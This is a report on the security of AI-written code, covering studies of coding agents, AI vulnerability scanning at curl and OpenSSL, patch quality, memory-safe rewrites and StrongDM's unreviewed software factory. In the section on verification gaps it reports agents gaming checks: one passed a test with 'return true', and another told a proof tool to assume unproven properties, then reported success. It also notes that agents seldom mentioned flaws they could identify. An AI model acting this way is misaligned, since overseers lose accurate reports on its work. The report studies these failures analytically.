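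### A missing length check in smart card software

One of the C tasks comes from OpenSC, open-source software for working with smart cards. Files on a smart card have paths, like files on a computer, and OpenSC stores each path in a fixed amount of memory. The agent had to complete a function that prepares a new file on one type of card. The function takes the path of the parent folder and adds a two-byte number that identifies the new file. If another file already has that number, the function tries the next one.

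The instructions described these steps but didn't mention that the parent's path might already fill the available space. In that case, the two extra bytes overwrite memory that belongs to something else. OpenSC has almost the same function for another card, called MyEID. In the secure version of the repository, the relevant part of the MyEID function works like this, with simplified code and names:

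```c
new_path = parent_path;
if (new_path.length >= MAX_PATH_LENGTH - 2) {
    return ERROR_NO_ROOM;
}
append_byte(&new_path, file_id / 256);
append_byte(&new_path, file_id % 256);
```

The first line copies the parent's path, and the last two add the identifier. The `if` block between them stops the function when there is no room for two more bytes. The insecure version of the repository is the same except that it lacks this block.

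Sun and colleagues published one GPT-5.6 Sol transcript for each version of the repository. In both, the agent searched the repository, found the MyEID function, noted that it matched the request and copied its logic. In the secure version it also copied the length check and the exploit failed, but the insecure version had no check to copy and the program crashed. The code built successfully in both runs, so the build didn't reveal the missing check. The reasoning in the transcripts is encrypted, so readers can't tell whether the model considered the length of the path in either run.

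A 91% success rate may not be a good measure of a model's security skill, because the agent in this successful run had good code to copy. If an agent wrote a function for invoices by copying the download function for files, which lacks an ownership check, the new function could lack one too.

### How much instructions help

Companies often tell agents to follow the conventions of an existing codebase, because consistent code is easier to maintain. When Sun and colleagues added this instruction to the C and C++ tasks, the difference in security between code written in secure and insecure surroundings grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. In web applications, insecure surrounding code reduced the security of GLM 5.3's code by 9.0 points with the instruction, up from 4.5 without it. The instruction also increased the benefit of secure surrounding code.

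Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every model in the C and C++ tasks. In web applications, Claude Opus 5 returned to the level it had reached with no neighbours, GLM 5.3 recovered partly, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve. The warned agents also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on all existing code rather than become better at telling good examples from bad ones.

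A general reminder to follow good security practice clearly improved the web applications that agents built with no neighbouring code, and it helped in the C and C++ tasks too. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was insecure. Across the five models, gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points between secure and insecure surroundings persisted with either the reminder or the warning. Adding a sentence about security takes little effort and helps, but many flaws remain, as they did with the human reviewers in the 2022 experiment.

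### Agents that can name their own flaw

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models to review vulnerable C and C++ code that each had written and say whether it contained bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. General warnings and reports of other bugs didn't count.

In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the model why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it was following another piece of code that had a similar vulnerability. A model may make up such explanations afterwards, but the controlled comparison supports this one, since changing only the neighbouring code changed what the models wrote.

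The agents rarely warned about flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A developer who received the code would usually have had no warning of the problem, even though the agent could have described it if asked.

Most of these failures therefore don't come from a lack of security knowledge. A company could have the agent review its own work before submitting it. On these figures, that review would catch many copied flaws but miss about three in ten. The experiment used only code known to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show how often the same models would report a flaw in safe code. A team that received many false alarms might stop reading them.

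Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied vulnerability becomes another example for later agents. In their web tasks, the damage grew as the number of insecure neighbours rose from one to five. However, they tested only a single contribution at a time, so a decline over many years is a prediction. Secure neighbours raised scores slightly more than insecure ones lowered them, which suggests that the cycle can also improve a company's code and is a good reason to repair old code before agents build on it.

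### Commits from almost 18,000 sessions

Experiments with chosen tasks can't show how often flaws appear in everyday work. SWE-chat, a dataset from Stanford University, records real sessions between developers and coding agents. Baumann and colleagues released it in April 2026, and their September revision covers almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public repositories. All the sessions come from developers who chose to install Entire, a logging tool that records whether the agent or a person wrote each committed line.

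The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on the repository before and after each commit, and counted how many findings had appeared and how many had disappeared.

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| A person only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A person and an agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| An agent, more than 99% of it | 0.47 | 0.08 |

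Baumann and colleagues calculate that commits written almost wholly by agents introduced roughly one finding per 2,100 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, which introduced roughly one per 8,300. Commits that a person and an agent wrote together were only slightly worse than human ones. If agents are the cause of the difference, it could matter a great deal, because the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

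There are several reasons to doubt that agents explain all of the new findings. One is that a single Semgrep rule produced 33% of them. The rule concerns GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically using small programs written by other people. Semgrep flags projects that refer to such a program by a version label, which its owner can later move to different code, instead of by a fixed identifier, which always refers to the same code. Attacks on the build process such as the XZ back door show that the risk is real, but it is narrow. If agents set up automatic builds more often than people do, they would collect more of these findings even if the rest of their code were just as safe.

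The line counts are also odd. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools every added line, commits written almost wholly by agents supplied only a few per cent of the lines, although they came from 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then have been very large, and some may have contained data or machine-generated files, which a scanner rarely flags. Such files would lower the human-only rate even if the code people wrote was no safer.

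Developers in the human-only group also used an agent to explain code, track down bugs or run commands, but they wrote the final code themselves. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using an agent. Developers who let the agent write all the code may also differ from those who don't in experience, care or the kind of software they build.

### Pull requests from five agents

Kraishan's result was much more favourable to agents. He collected 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, along with 4,027 by people, from public repositories with more than 100 stars. His program searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines for patterns associated with eight types of weakness. Enough code in those languages was available for 8,933 of the pull requests.

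At least one suspicious pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents did better on two weaknesses in particular:

- Passwords or keys typed directly into the source code appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.
- Commands that run a piece of text as code appeared in 0.2% of agent pull requests and 0.8% of human ones.

No weakness type was significantly more common in the agents' code. The result for passwords is plausible because a person testing in a hurry may paste in a real key and forget to remove it, while an agent often doesn't have one.

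The share with a suspicious pattern was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure is based on about 23 pull requests, and its typical change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people, which left more places for a pattern to appear. Per line, Claude Code was only negligibly worse than people. Codex supplied well over half of the agent code that Kraishan analysed, so the average for "agents" mostly reflects Codex.

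Pattern matching can also badly overcount weaknesses. An early version of Kraishan's search for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count about 150-fold until he corrected it. He calls the matches "smells" because nobody has confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

### Who uses agents, and for what

The studies by Baumann and Kraishan suggest opposite conclusions, but they measure largely different things. The build-label rule that produced a third of the SWE-chat findings applies to configuration files, which Kraishan's search didn't cover. Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, while Baumann and colleagues counted findings per line. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, so they describe older agents. Contributors to a popular project also expect someone to review their pull requests, whereas some of the SWE-chat developers were working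 on their own repositories.

Neither study assigned work at random. If a team writes its own login code and gives its agents the documentation and the tests, the agents will look very safe, because documentation offers few chances to create a vulnerability. If a beginner asks an agent to build an online shop, the agent has to write the login page, the database queries and the payment form, and its code will have more security findings per line than the code the team's engineers wrote. Kraishan limited this problem by taking his human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, but most of the ag-written contributions came from other repositories.

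A fair comparison would give agents and experienced engineers the same security-critical tasks in the same repository, and then have attackers examine both sets of code. Scanners can't replace the attackers, because scanners recognise patterns and the worst mistakes often don't match any. None of Kraishan's eight weakness types covers permissions, so his search would count the download function as clean even if an agent or a person had left out the ownership check.

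## Using AI to find and repair vulnerabilities

AI systems can also search existing code for flaws so that somebody can repair them before an attacker finds them. The best argument for this use is that most code never gets a careful security check. An AI system can examine code that no person has time to review, including old code that everybody assumes someone else has checked.

Such searches have turned up old flaws even in software that specialists had studied for decades. In June 2026 the maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks with an estimated 30 billion installations, fixed a flaw dating from March 2001. AISLE, a company that develops AI security tools, had found it. According to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*, the library could reuse an open connection after the user's certificate had changed, which might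 let a program act under the wrong identity. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, the library behind much of the web's encryption, fixed twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a statement quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), AISLE claims to have discovered all twelve. TechRadar reports that some had been there since 1998.

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thinks the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos model was mostly marketing. Yet Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, also calls AI analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind. They notice when code contradicts its own comments, and they can check code for platforms on which his team can't run other analysers. They also know the rules of the network protocols that curl has to follow. Attackers can use the same tools, he adds, so a project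 that doesn't use them gives attackers time to find its flaws first. That argument holds even if AI misses a great deal.

### From a suspicion to a repaired system

After a flaw is found, somebody has to reproduce it, judge its severity, and write and test a patch. The maintainers then have to accept and release the patch, and users have to install it. A flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported to curl in September 2026 went through all of these steps. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects.

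The flaw was a use-after-free. In this kind of mistake, a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it (a note of its address) and later uses the memory as if nothing had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains how a malicious server could exploit it:

1. The server interrupts an upload. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to its record of that transfer.
2. The application that is using curl releases the memory that held the record.
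3. While shutting down, curl follows the old pointer and downloads more data from the server. The data can land in the memory that held the record.
4. The record included the address of a function for curl to call. If the server has replaced that address, curl runs code of the attacker's choosing.

Tong's report included a complete setup that the curl team could use to trigger the flaw. The team rated it high rather than critical because an attack needed an upload of about 135 KB and precise knowledge of how the victim's memory was arranged. A failed attempt would most likely just crash the program. The team confirmed the flaw within hours on September 15. Although it released the urgent repair two weeks earlier than planned, the repair did not reach the public until October 14, four weeks later.

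Users then had to install the fixed version, which the maintainers can't do for them. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. The company wanted help upgrading it, but thousands of Windows applications use the library and many install their own copy. Only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. For this reason, SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that the number of vulnerabilities found is not an outcome.

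### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities most software contains, so nobody can say what share of them a search has found. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting vulnerabilities for competitors to find. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, describes how teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help.

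In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AIxCC competition, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%, in an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, which means the systems found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA's announcement instead gives 86% and 68%, which match the total of 63 challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H. The announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but that share is 80%.

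These counts combine all the teams' results. A company running only one of the systems would probably have found fewer flaws, and even the systems together missed at least nine.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They produced 11 patches for these, all for Java. Six flaws are too few for a firm conclusion about C, but the gap matters because C allows memory errors.

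DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, where demonstrating a flaw and patching it could each count as a success. Dividing the total computing cost of $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. That is still much less than the largest rewards companies pay for bug reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it excludes the time maintainers would spend checking the results.

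### The numbers behind Project Glasswing

AI systems have improved since that final. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found and fixed in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic doesn't compare the time or computing used in the two searches, so the change of model may not explain all of the increase.

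The same update claims that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It doesn't give the number of reports that the partners rejected, or the number of flaws they repaired. Anthropic published much fuller figures for its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities of any severity | 23,019 |
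| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) |

Few of the model's reports were false alarms, but its severity ratings were too high for about three in ten of the real flaws. Anthropic projects that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, assuming the flaws people have checked are typical of the rest.

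By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to 680 projects. The company knew that 629 of them (12%) had been patched. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 total findings.

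The dashboard's 12% is a fairer fix rate than the figure of fewer than 1%, though it is still poor. Most of the findings behind the lower figure had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. The 217 also looks too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVE) to Anthropic.

VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying. The ledger had two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later, by which time Anthropic had also withdrawn 419 other findings. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. But a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else has also found, so duplicates are better evidence of wasted effort than of inaccuracy. If friendly researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be too.

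VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Many of the flaws may have been too minor to be worth exploiting, or maintainers may have repaired them before attackers could use them, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### What maintainers say about the reports

curl's team has published its verdict on two scans by Anthropic's tools. By the time of the first, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year, so the easiest flaws had gone.

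| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity. The November rate of 11% may be so far below Anthropic's figure of over 90% because the two measure different things. By Stenberg's count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. The scanner was good at finding mistakes in the code but bad at judging whether an attacker could exploit them. Stenberg has the same complaint about human reporters. His team had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the November rate.

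Reports of invented vulnerabilities, which maintainers used to complain about, have almost disappeared. Stenberg dates the change to spring 2026 and says the new problem is a high volume of good reports. Curl received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, and all of them involved AI. Many were so long that they were slow to read, and described combinations of options that no real application would use.

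curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Since October 26 they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Searching for vulnerabilities has therefore also created some risk, although curl's users are probably still better off with the flaws found.

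One of the January flaws in OpenSSL was a missing check that could let a malformed file overwrite memory. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a third person from another organisation with finding it, and Tomáš Mráz with developing the fix. AISLE may have been the first to find it, but it wasn't the only one.

### Why finding has outrun patching

A company can search for vulnerabilities faster by paying for more computers, but the few people who know the project well enough must still judge each repair. Anthropic told maintainers in October 2026 that it had over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). From early September to early November, the total grew by roughly 215 a day.

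OSS Scanner deals with this backlog by letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Both measures inform maintainers sooner, but they move the checking from a well-funded company to projects that often depend on volunteers. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

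Part of the delay comes from how open-source work is organised rather than from any limit of AI. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to accept each change. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the patches were correct. Money could also help open-source projects. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others provided $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the vulnerabilities.

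### What a wrong patch does

Suppose an agent learns that Alice can read Bob's tax return by asking the download function for file 1042. It adds these lines:

```python
    if record.owner_id != request.args.get("user_id", type=int):
        abort(404)
```

This patch leaves the flaw in place, even though it looks very much like the correct repair and Alice's original request now fails. The code takes the user's identity from the web address, where Alice can type Bob's number.

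A patch can also break another rule. If the website lets Bob share files with his accountant, a check that admits only the owner will lock the accountant out. A patch can also add a new flaw. An agent might block Alice but, to help investigators, log every refused request along with the secret cookie that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who can read the log could then take over those users' accounts. All three patches would pass a test that only replayed Alice's original request.

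One of the 45 reports on curl got the issue backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg writes that some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, called some AI patches "pretty good". The foundation is a partner in the project, but Kroah-Hartman has a reputation for being hard to please.

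Results for AI repairs vary with the test. Competitors in DARPA's final patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, while in Surikov's study, the scanner reported a new kind of problem after 15 to 22% of repairs. DARPA's figure describes 2025 systems, and Surikov's relies on a scanner that can raise false alarms. Neither figure measures how often a current model's patch would withstand an attacker determined to bypass it.

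Human patches are often incomplete too. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for omissions in them and for similar mistakes in nearby code. This is a good use of AI, and a project could do the same before releasing a patch.

### Rewriting code in a memory-safe language

Changing the programming language can rule out a whole class of flaws that patches remove one at a time. In C and Zig, the programmer must avoid using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects programs that could make this mistake, except in sections that the programmer has marked as unsafe. Stenberg accepts that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented curl's use-after-free.

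Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI has made them much cheaper. In July 2026 one engineer supervised the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. A careful reader covering 400 lines a day would need more than five working years to read that much code, so engineers have to rely mainly on the compiler and the tests for confidence in a port like this.

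The Rust compiler can help with memory errors such as use-after-free and writing past the end of a buffer, but not with a missing check on who owns a file. A faithful port of the download function would still let Alice read Bob's file. Weak encryption and passwords in logs would also remain.

The share of vulnerabilities that a memory-safe language would prevent depends on the program. Of the 81 that curl's team had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg attributes 14, or 17%, to mistakes that such a language would most likely have prevented. He counts every flaw equally, however, and the use-after-free was one of the worst in curl for years, so preventing those 14 could remove much more than 17% of the danger.

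A rewrite can also miss fixes made to the original. In autumn 2026 an outside developer or team used agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600. During those weeks, the original project merged about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked, and repaired a few vulnerabilities. Someone would have to port every later fix to the copy, or it would slowly become less secure than the original.

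Stenberg has worked on the C version for almost thirty years and opposes rewrites on principle, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his team is also removing the causes of use-after-free errors without switching languages. It is replacing internal pointers with identifiers that curl looks up each time, which is slightly slower but safer when other code has a bug.

### Whether AI that finds more flaws can replace people

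The Mythos report of May 2026 stated that a scan of curl had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the code already contained a use-after-free. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2, která umožňuje spustit kód* lists the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, and the scan examined code written shortly before version 8.21.0. Another search by Anthropic found the flaw four months later.

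AI therefore caught a serious flaw that curl's engineers had missed. But the earlier AI report would have been a poor reason to stop looking, because a defender has to worry about the serious vulnerabilities that nobody has found, however many a searcher gets credit for finding.

Finding every serious flaw in a program is hard even with a high success rate on each one. If a program has 20 serious flaws and an AI system has a 95% chance of finding each, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all. A human team with a 50% chance per flaw would have about one chance in a million. The need to avoid serious omissions is therefore not a reason to use people instead of AI. But if the two work together and their misses are unrelated, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 60%, so adding even a much weaker human search can be worthwhile.

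AI's record of finding vulnerabilities also doesn't show that it can replace engineers, because there is more work to do after finding a possible flaw. AI already helps with several of the later steps, and it may eventually do most of them well. For example, reports now usually include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job. But at curl, the maintainers decided that 40 of the 45 reported vulnerabilities weren't vulnerabilities, and they rejected the change that would have introduced a real one.

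## What tests, analysers and proofs leave unchecked

A company that stops reading its code has to rely on automatic checks, each of which establishes something narrower than security. The verification gap is the difference between what a program's checks establish and what its security requires.

A verification gap is a property of the code that no test, analyser or proof checks. Unlike a bug, it can exist even where the code is correct. Suppose an engineer has added a check to the download function that the user owns the file, but no test covers it. If an AI agent later deletes the check while tidying up the function, every test will still pass and Alice will be able to read Bob's tax return.

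The original function probably contains an ordinary bug too. If a customer asks for a file number that doesn't exist and the database call returns nothing, reading `record.path` fails and the customer sees a server error. Automatic checks find mistakes like this easily, because a crash is wrong in almost any program.

### Four checks on the download function

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An obvious test for the download function logs in as Alice and asks for her own file:

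```python
def test_download(client):
    client.login("alice")
    assert client.get("/files/1041").status_code == 200
```

Status 200 means success. This test would catch a broken database query or a misspelt name. It also runs every line in the function's body, so a tool that measures how much code the tests exercise would report 100%. A missing line can't lower that figure. One more line in the test would expose the flaw:

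```python
    assert client.get("/files/1042").status_code == 404
```

Testers call this a negative test because it checks that the program refuses something. It takes seconds to write once someone has thought of Alice asking for Bob's file.

A static analyser would catch a visitor's text reaching a database command, but here the visitor supplies only a whole number, so there is no familiar pattern to match. The team could write its own rule requiring every function that loads a file record to compare the record's owner with some other value. That rule would flag the original five lines, but it would accept the faulty patch that compared the owner with a `user_id` in the web address.

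A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of random inputs and usually checks only for crashes. It works well on memory errors in C, such as the missing length check in OpenSC, because such errors often crash the program. A fuzzer logged in as Alice would soon trigger the server error for missing files. It would probably also download Bob's tax return many times and record each download as a normal response. If the team set the fuzzer to check that every file it received belonged to Alice, it would find the flaw almost at once.

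An end-to-end scenario tests a customer's whole task on a running copy of the software. For example, Bob uploads a file and shares it with his accountant, who opens it. This scenario would catch the patch that locked the accountant out, which a test of Bob's own downloads would miss. It would catch the missing ownership check only if someone in it, like Alice, tried to open a file that wasn't theirs.

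Any of the four methods could find this flaw with little effort once somebody had stated the rule it breaks. When companies hand the testing to AI as well, it matters a lot who states that rule.

### When one agent writes the code, the tests and the specification

Suppose an agent receives the request "let customers download their files" and decides to identify customers by the `user_id` in the web address. It writes a specification that requires the function to return a file only if that number matches the owner's, and tests that check that a request for Bob's file with Alice's number is refused. The code meets the specification and passes the tests, but Alice can still get Bob's file by typing his number into the address. The code, specification and tests all repeat the agent's mistake of trusting a number that the customer can change, so their agreement adds very little assurance.

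*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at secunet, a German security company, in which agents running on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software, including FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. All the automatic proofs succeeded, and so did the published tests for the smallest size. The published tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

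Those tests helped because they came from outside the project. Anyone implementing a public encryption standard can compare results with published values or another program. A website's rules about who may open which file have no such outside reference, so someone at the company usually has to supply the rules. SRLabs considers this kind of code the highest-risk gap in AI-written software. For changes to authorisation, identity or payments, it recommends that teams write down the rules that must always hold, add at least one negative test, and find a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

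Agents also sometimes pass a check by getting around it. At StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, agents discovered that a function consisting of `return true` passes a narrowly written test. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some properties of its code inserted a command telling the proof tool to assume them, and then reported success. A person caught this, and the team banned the command for that purpose. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof. The team couldn't ban exclusions outright, because code that handles network connections needs them.

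The way laboratories train coding models may encourage this behaviour. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), by Dex Horthy of the software company HumanLayer, outlines a typical training exercise. The agent receives a project as it stood before a known repair, with the repair and its tests hidden. When the agent has finished, the training program undoes any edits the agent made to the existing tests, so that it can't pass by weakening them. The program then adds the hidden tests and gives a reward only if all the tests pass. But a flaw in the new code that no test covers does not reduce the reward.

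Horthy's own concern is code that becomes hard to maintain, and he acknowledges that existing benchmarks can't prove his wider claim that quality is declining. He describes a useful safeguard from the FrontierCode benchmark, which requires an agent's new tests to fail on the old code. This rule would reject the download function test that only requests Alice's own file, because the original five lines already pass it.

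Neither McCarthy's account of StrongDM nor Philipp's gives a rate for this behaviour, and it isn't universal. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that a search for it found no evidence in a compiler written by agents or in the agents' later repairs.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM trusted automatic checks more than most companies did. Its three-person AI team started on July 14, 2025, with a charter whose most important line was "Hands off!" In February 2026 the team's leader, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, published its rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). Under these rules, people must neither write code nor review it. They still describe what the software should do and which constraints matter, and agents then write the code, test it and revise it until the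 results are good enough.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, recounts a visit in October 2025 to StrongDM's AI team, who showed him software that helped to manage users' permissions across several connected services (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). He called security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

The team treats its own source code much as AI researchers treat the numbers inside a trained model. According to StrongDM's *Techniques*, it judges correctness only from what the software does when it runs. Ordinary tests weren't enough for this, because an agent that can edit a test can change it to match faulty code. The team made three changes to how it tests:

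1. It wrote scenarios, which are descriptions of a user's task from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. This resembles the practice of testing a model on data that it never saw in training. Willison compares it to hiring an outside team of aggressive testers.
2. It built working copies of six services that its software connects to: Okta, which handles company logins, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. An agent received a service's public documentation and wrote an imitation of it. The team then used popular programs that connect to the real service as a test of compatibility. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes comparing each copy with the live service until no more differences turned up.
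3. It replaced pass or fail with a "satisfaction" score, which is the share of all recorded runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model judges the runs. The team wanted a score of this kind because much of its software contains AI components that don't behave identically every time.

The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' limits, and test failures that would be too dangerous to cause on a live system. Most software gets much less testing than this. Keeping the scenarios away from the agents also directly addresses the `return true` problem.

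The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price.

### Why a high average doesn't limit an attacker

Suppose the team that owns the download function runs 10,000 scenarios, and in five of them a customer tries to open somebody else's file. If the software hands over the file all five times and handles the other scenarios correctly, its satisfaction score is 99.95%, and it would have been 100% if nobody had written those five scenarios.

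Running more scenarios increases confidence only about users who behave like the ones in the scenarios. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such users is below 0.1%, since a program that failed on average once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all. An attacker, however, chooses requests to cause a failure, and after finding one that works can repeat it for every file on the site.

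Asking whether the user is satisfied can also give the wrong answer. If Alice requests Bob's file 1042 and promptly receives it, she is satisfied, but Bob is harmed and doesn't appear in the run. A judge would have to know the ownership rule to mark the run as a failure.

Conventional pass-or-fail tests have limits similar to those of StrongDM's method. But a company can use an average score to justify releasing software despite a failure that should have stopped the release. A team could avoid this by scoring convenience as a percentage and refusing to ship if any security rule is breached. It could also use the copied services to run thousands of simulated attacks an hour. McCarthy doesn't describe any scenarios written from an attacker's point of view, though StrongDM's team may have had some.

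Tests against a copy of a service can also miss flaws that appear only with the real one. Suppose the real login service takes a minute to cut off an employee whose account has been closed, while the copy does it instantly. Software that works with the copy could leave a dismissed employee connected for that minute. Comparing the copy with the original would reveal this only if somebody had tried closing an account during a session. Popular client programs are a good guide to what ordinary customers do, but attackers look for behaviour that ordinary customers never trigger.

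Judging software only by its behaviour is especially risky when someone has hidden malicious code in it. The XZ back door let in only a person who held the attacker's secret key, so no test scenario would have opened it by chance, and the half-second delay that exposed it would probably have seemed normal. StrongDM's agents also copy working patterns from existing code. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested readily copied insecure code, so this practice could spread a flaw in code that nobody has read.

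Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same class of technology writes and judges the code, so the AI author and AI reviewer may miss the same thing. It also points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer cannot tell whether 98% is good. The first problem extends beyond this method, but the second objection is hard to answer because even a well-informed customer would need to see the scenarios to know what the score covers.

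It is less clear how much StrongDM lost by dropping human review. Given the Zurich results, ordinary review may add little to thousands of scenarios, but the company's rule also excludes reviewers told to look for security problems.

### What became of the method

Delinea, another company that controls access to sensitive systems, was already buying StrongDM when McCarthy published the rules. It had announced the agreement on January 15 (Delinea, 2026), and it completed the purchase on March 5 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*).

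At least one of the AI team's tools appears to have become part of a commercial security product. StrongDM lists an identity system called StrongDM ID among the tools its AI team built. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced that it and Delinea would use StrongDM ID in a joint product for companies with software factories. A person must use a physical key to approve each major step an AI system takes, such as releasing new code to customers. Early customers were to get access from the second quarter of 2026.

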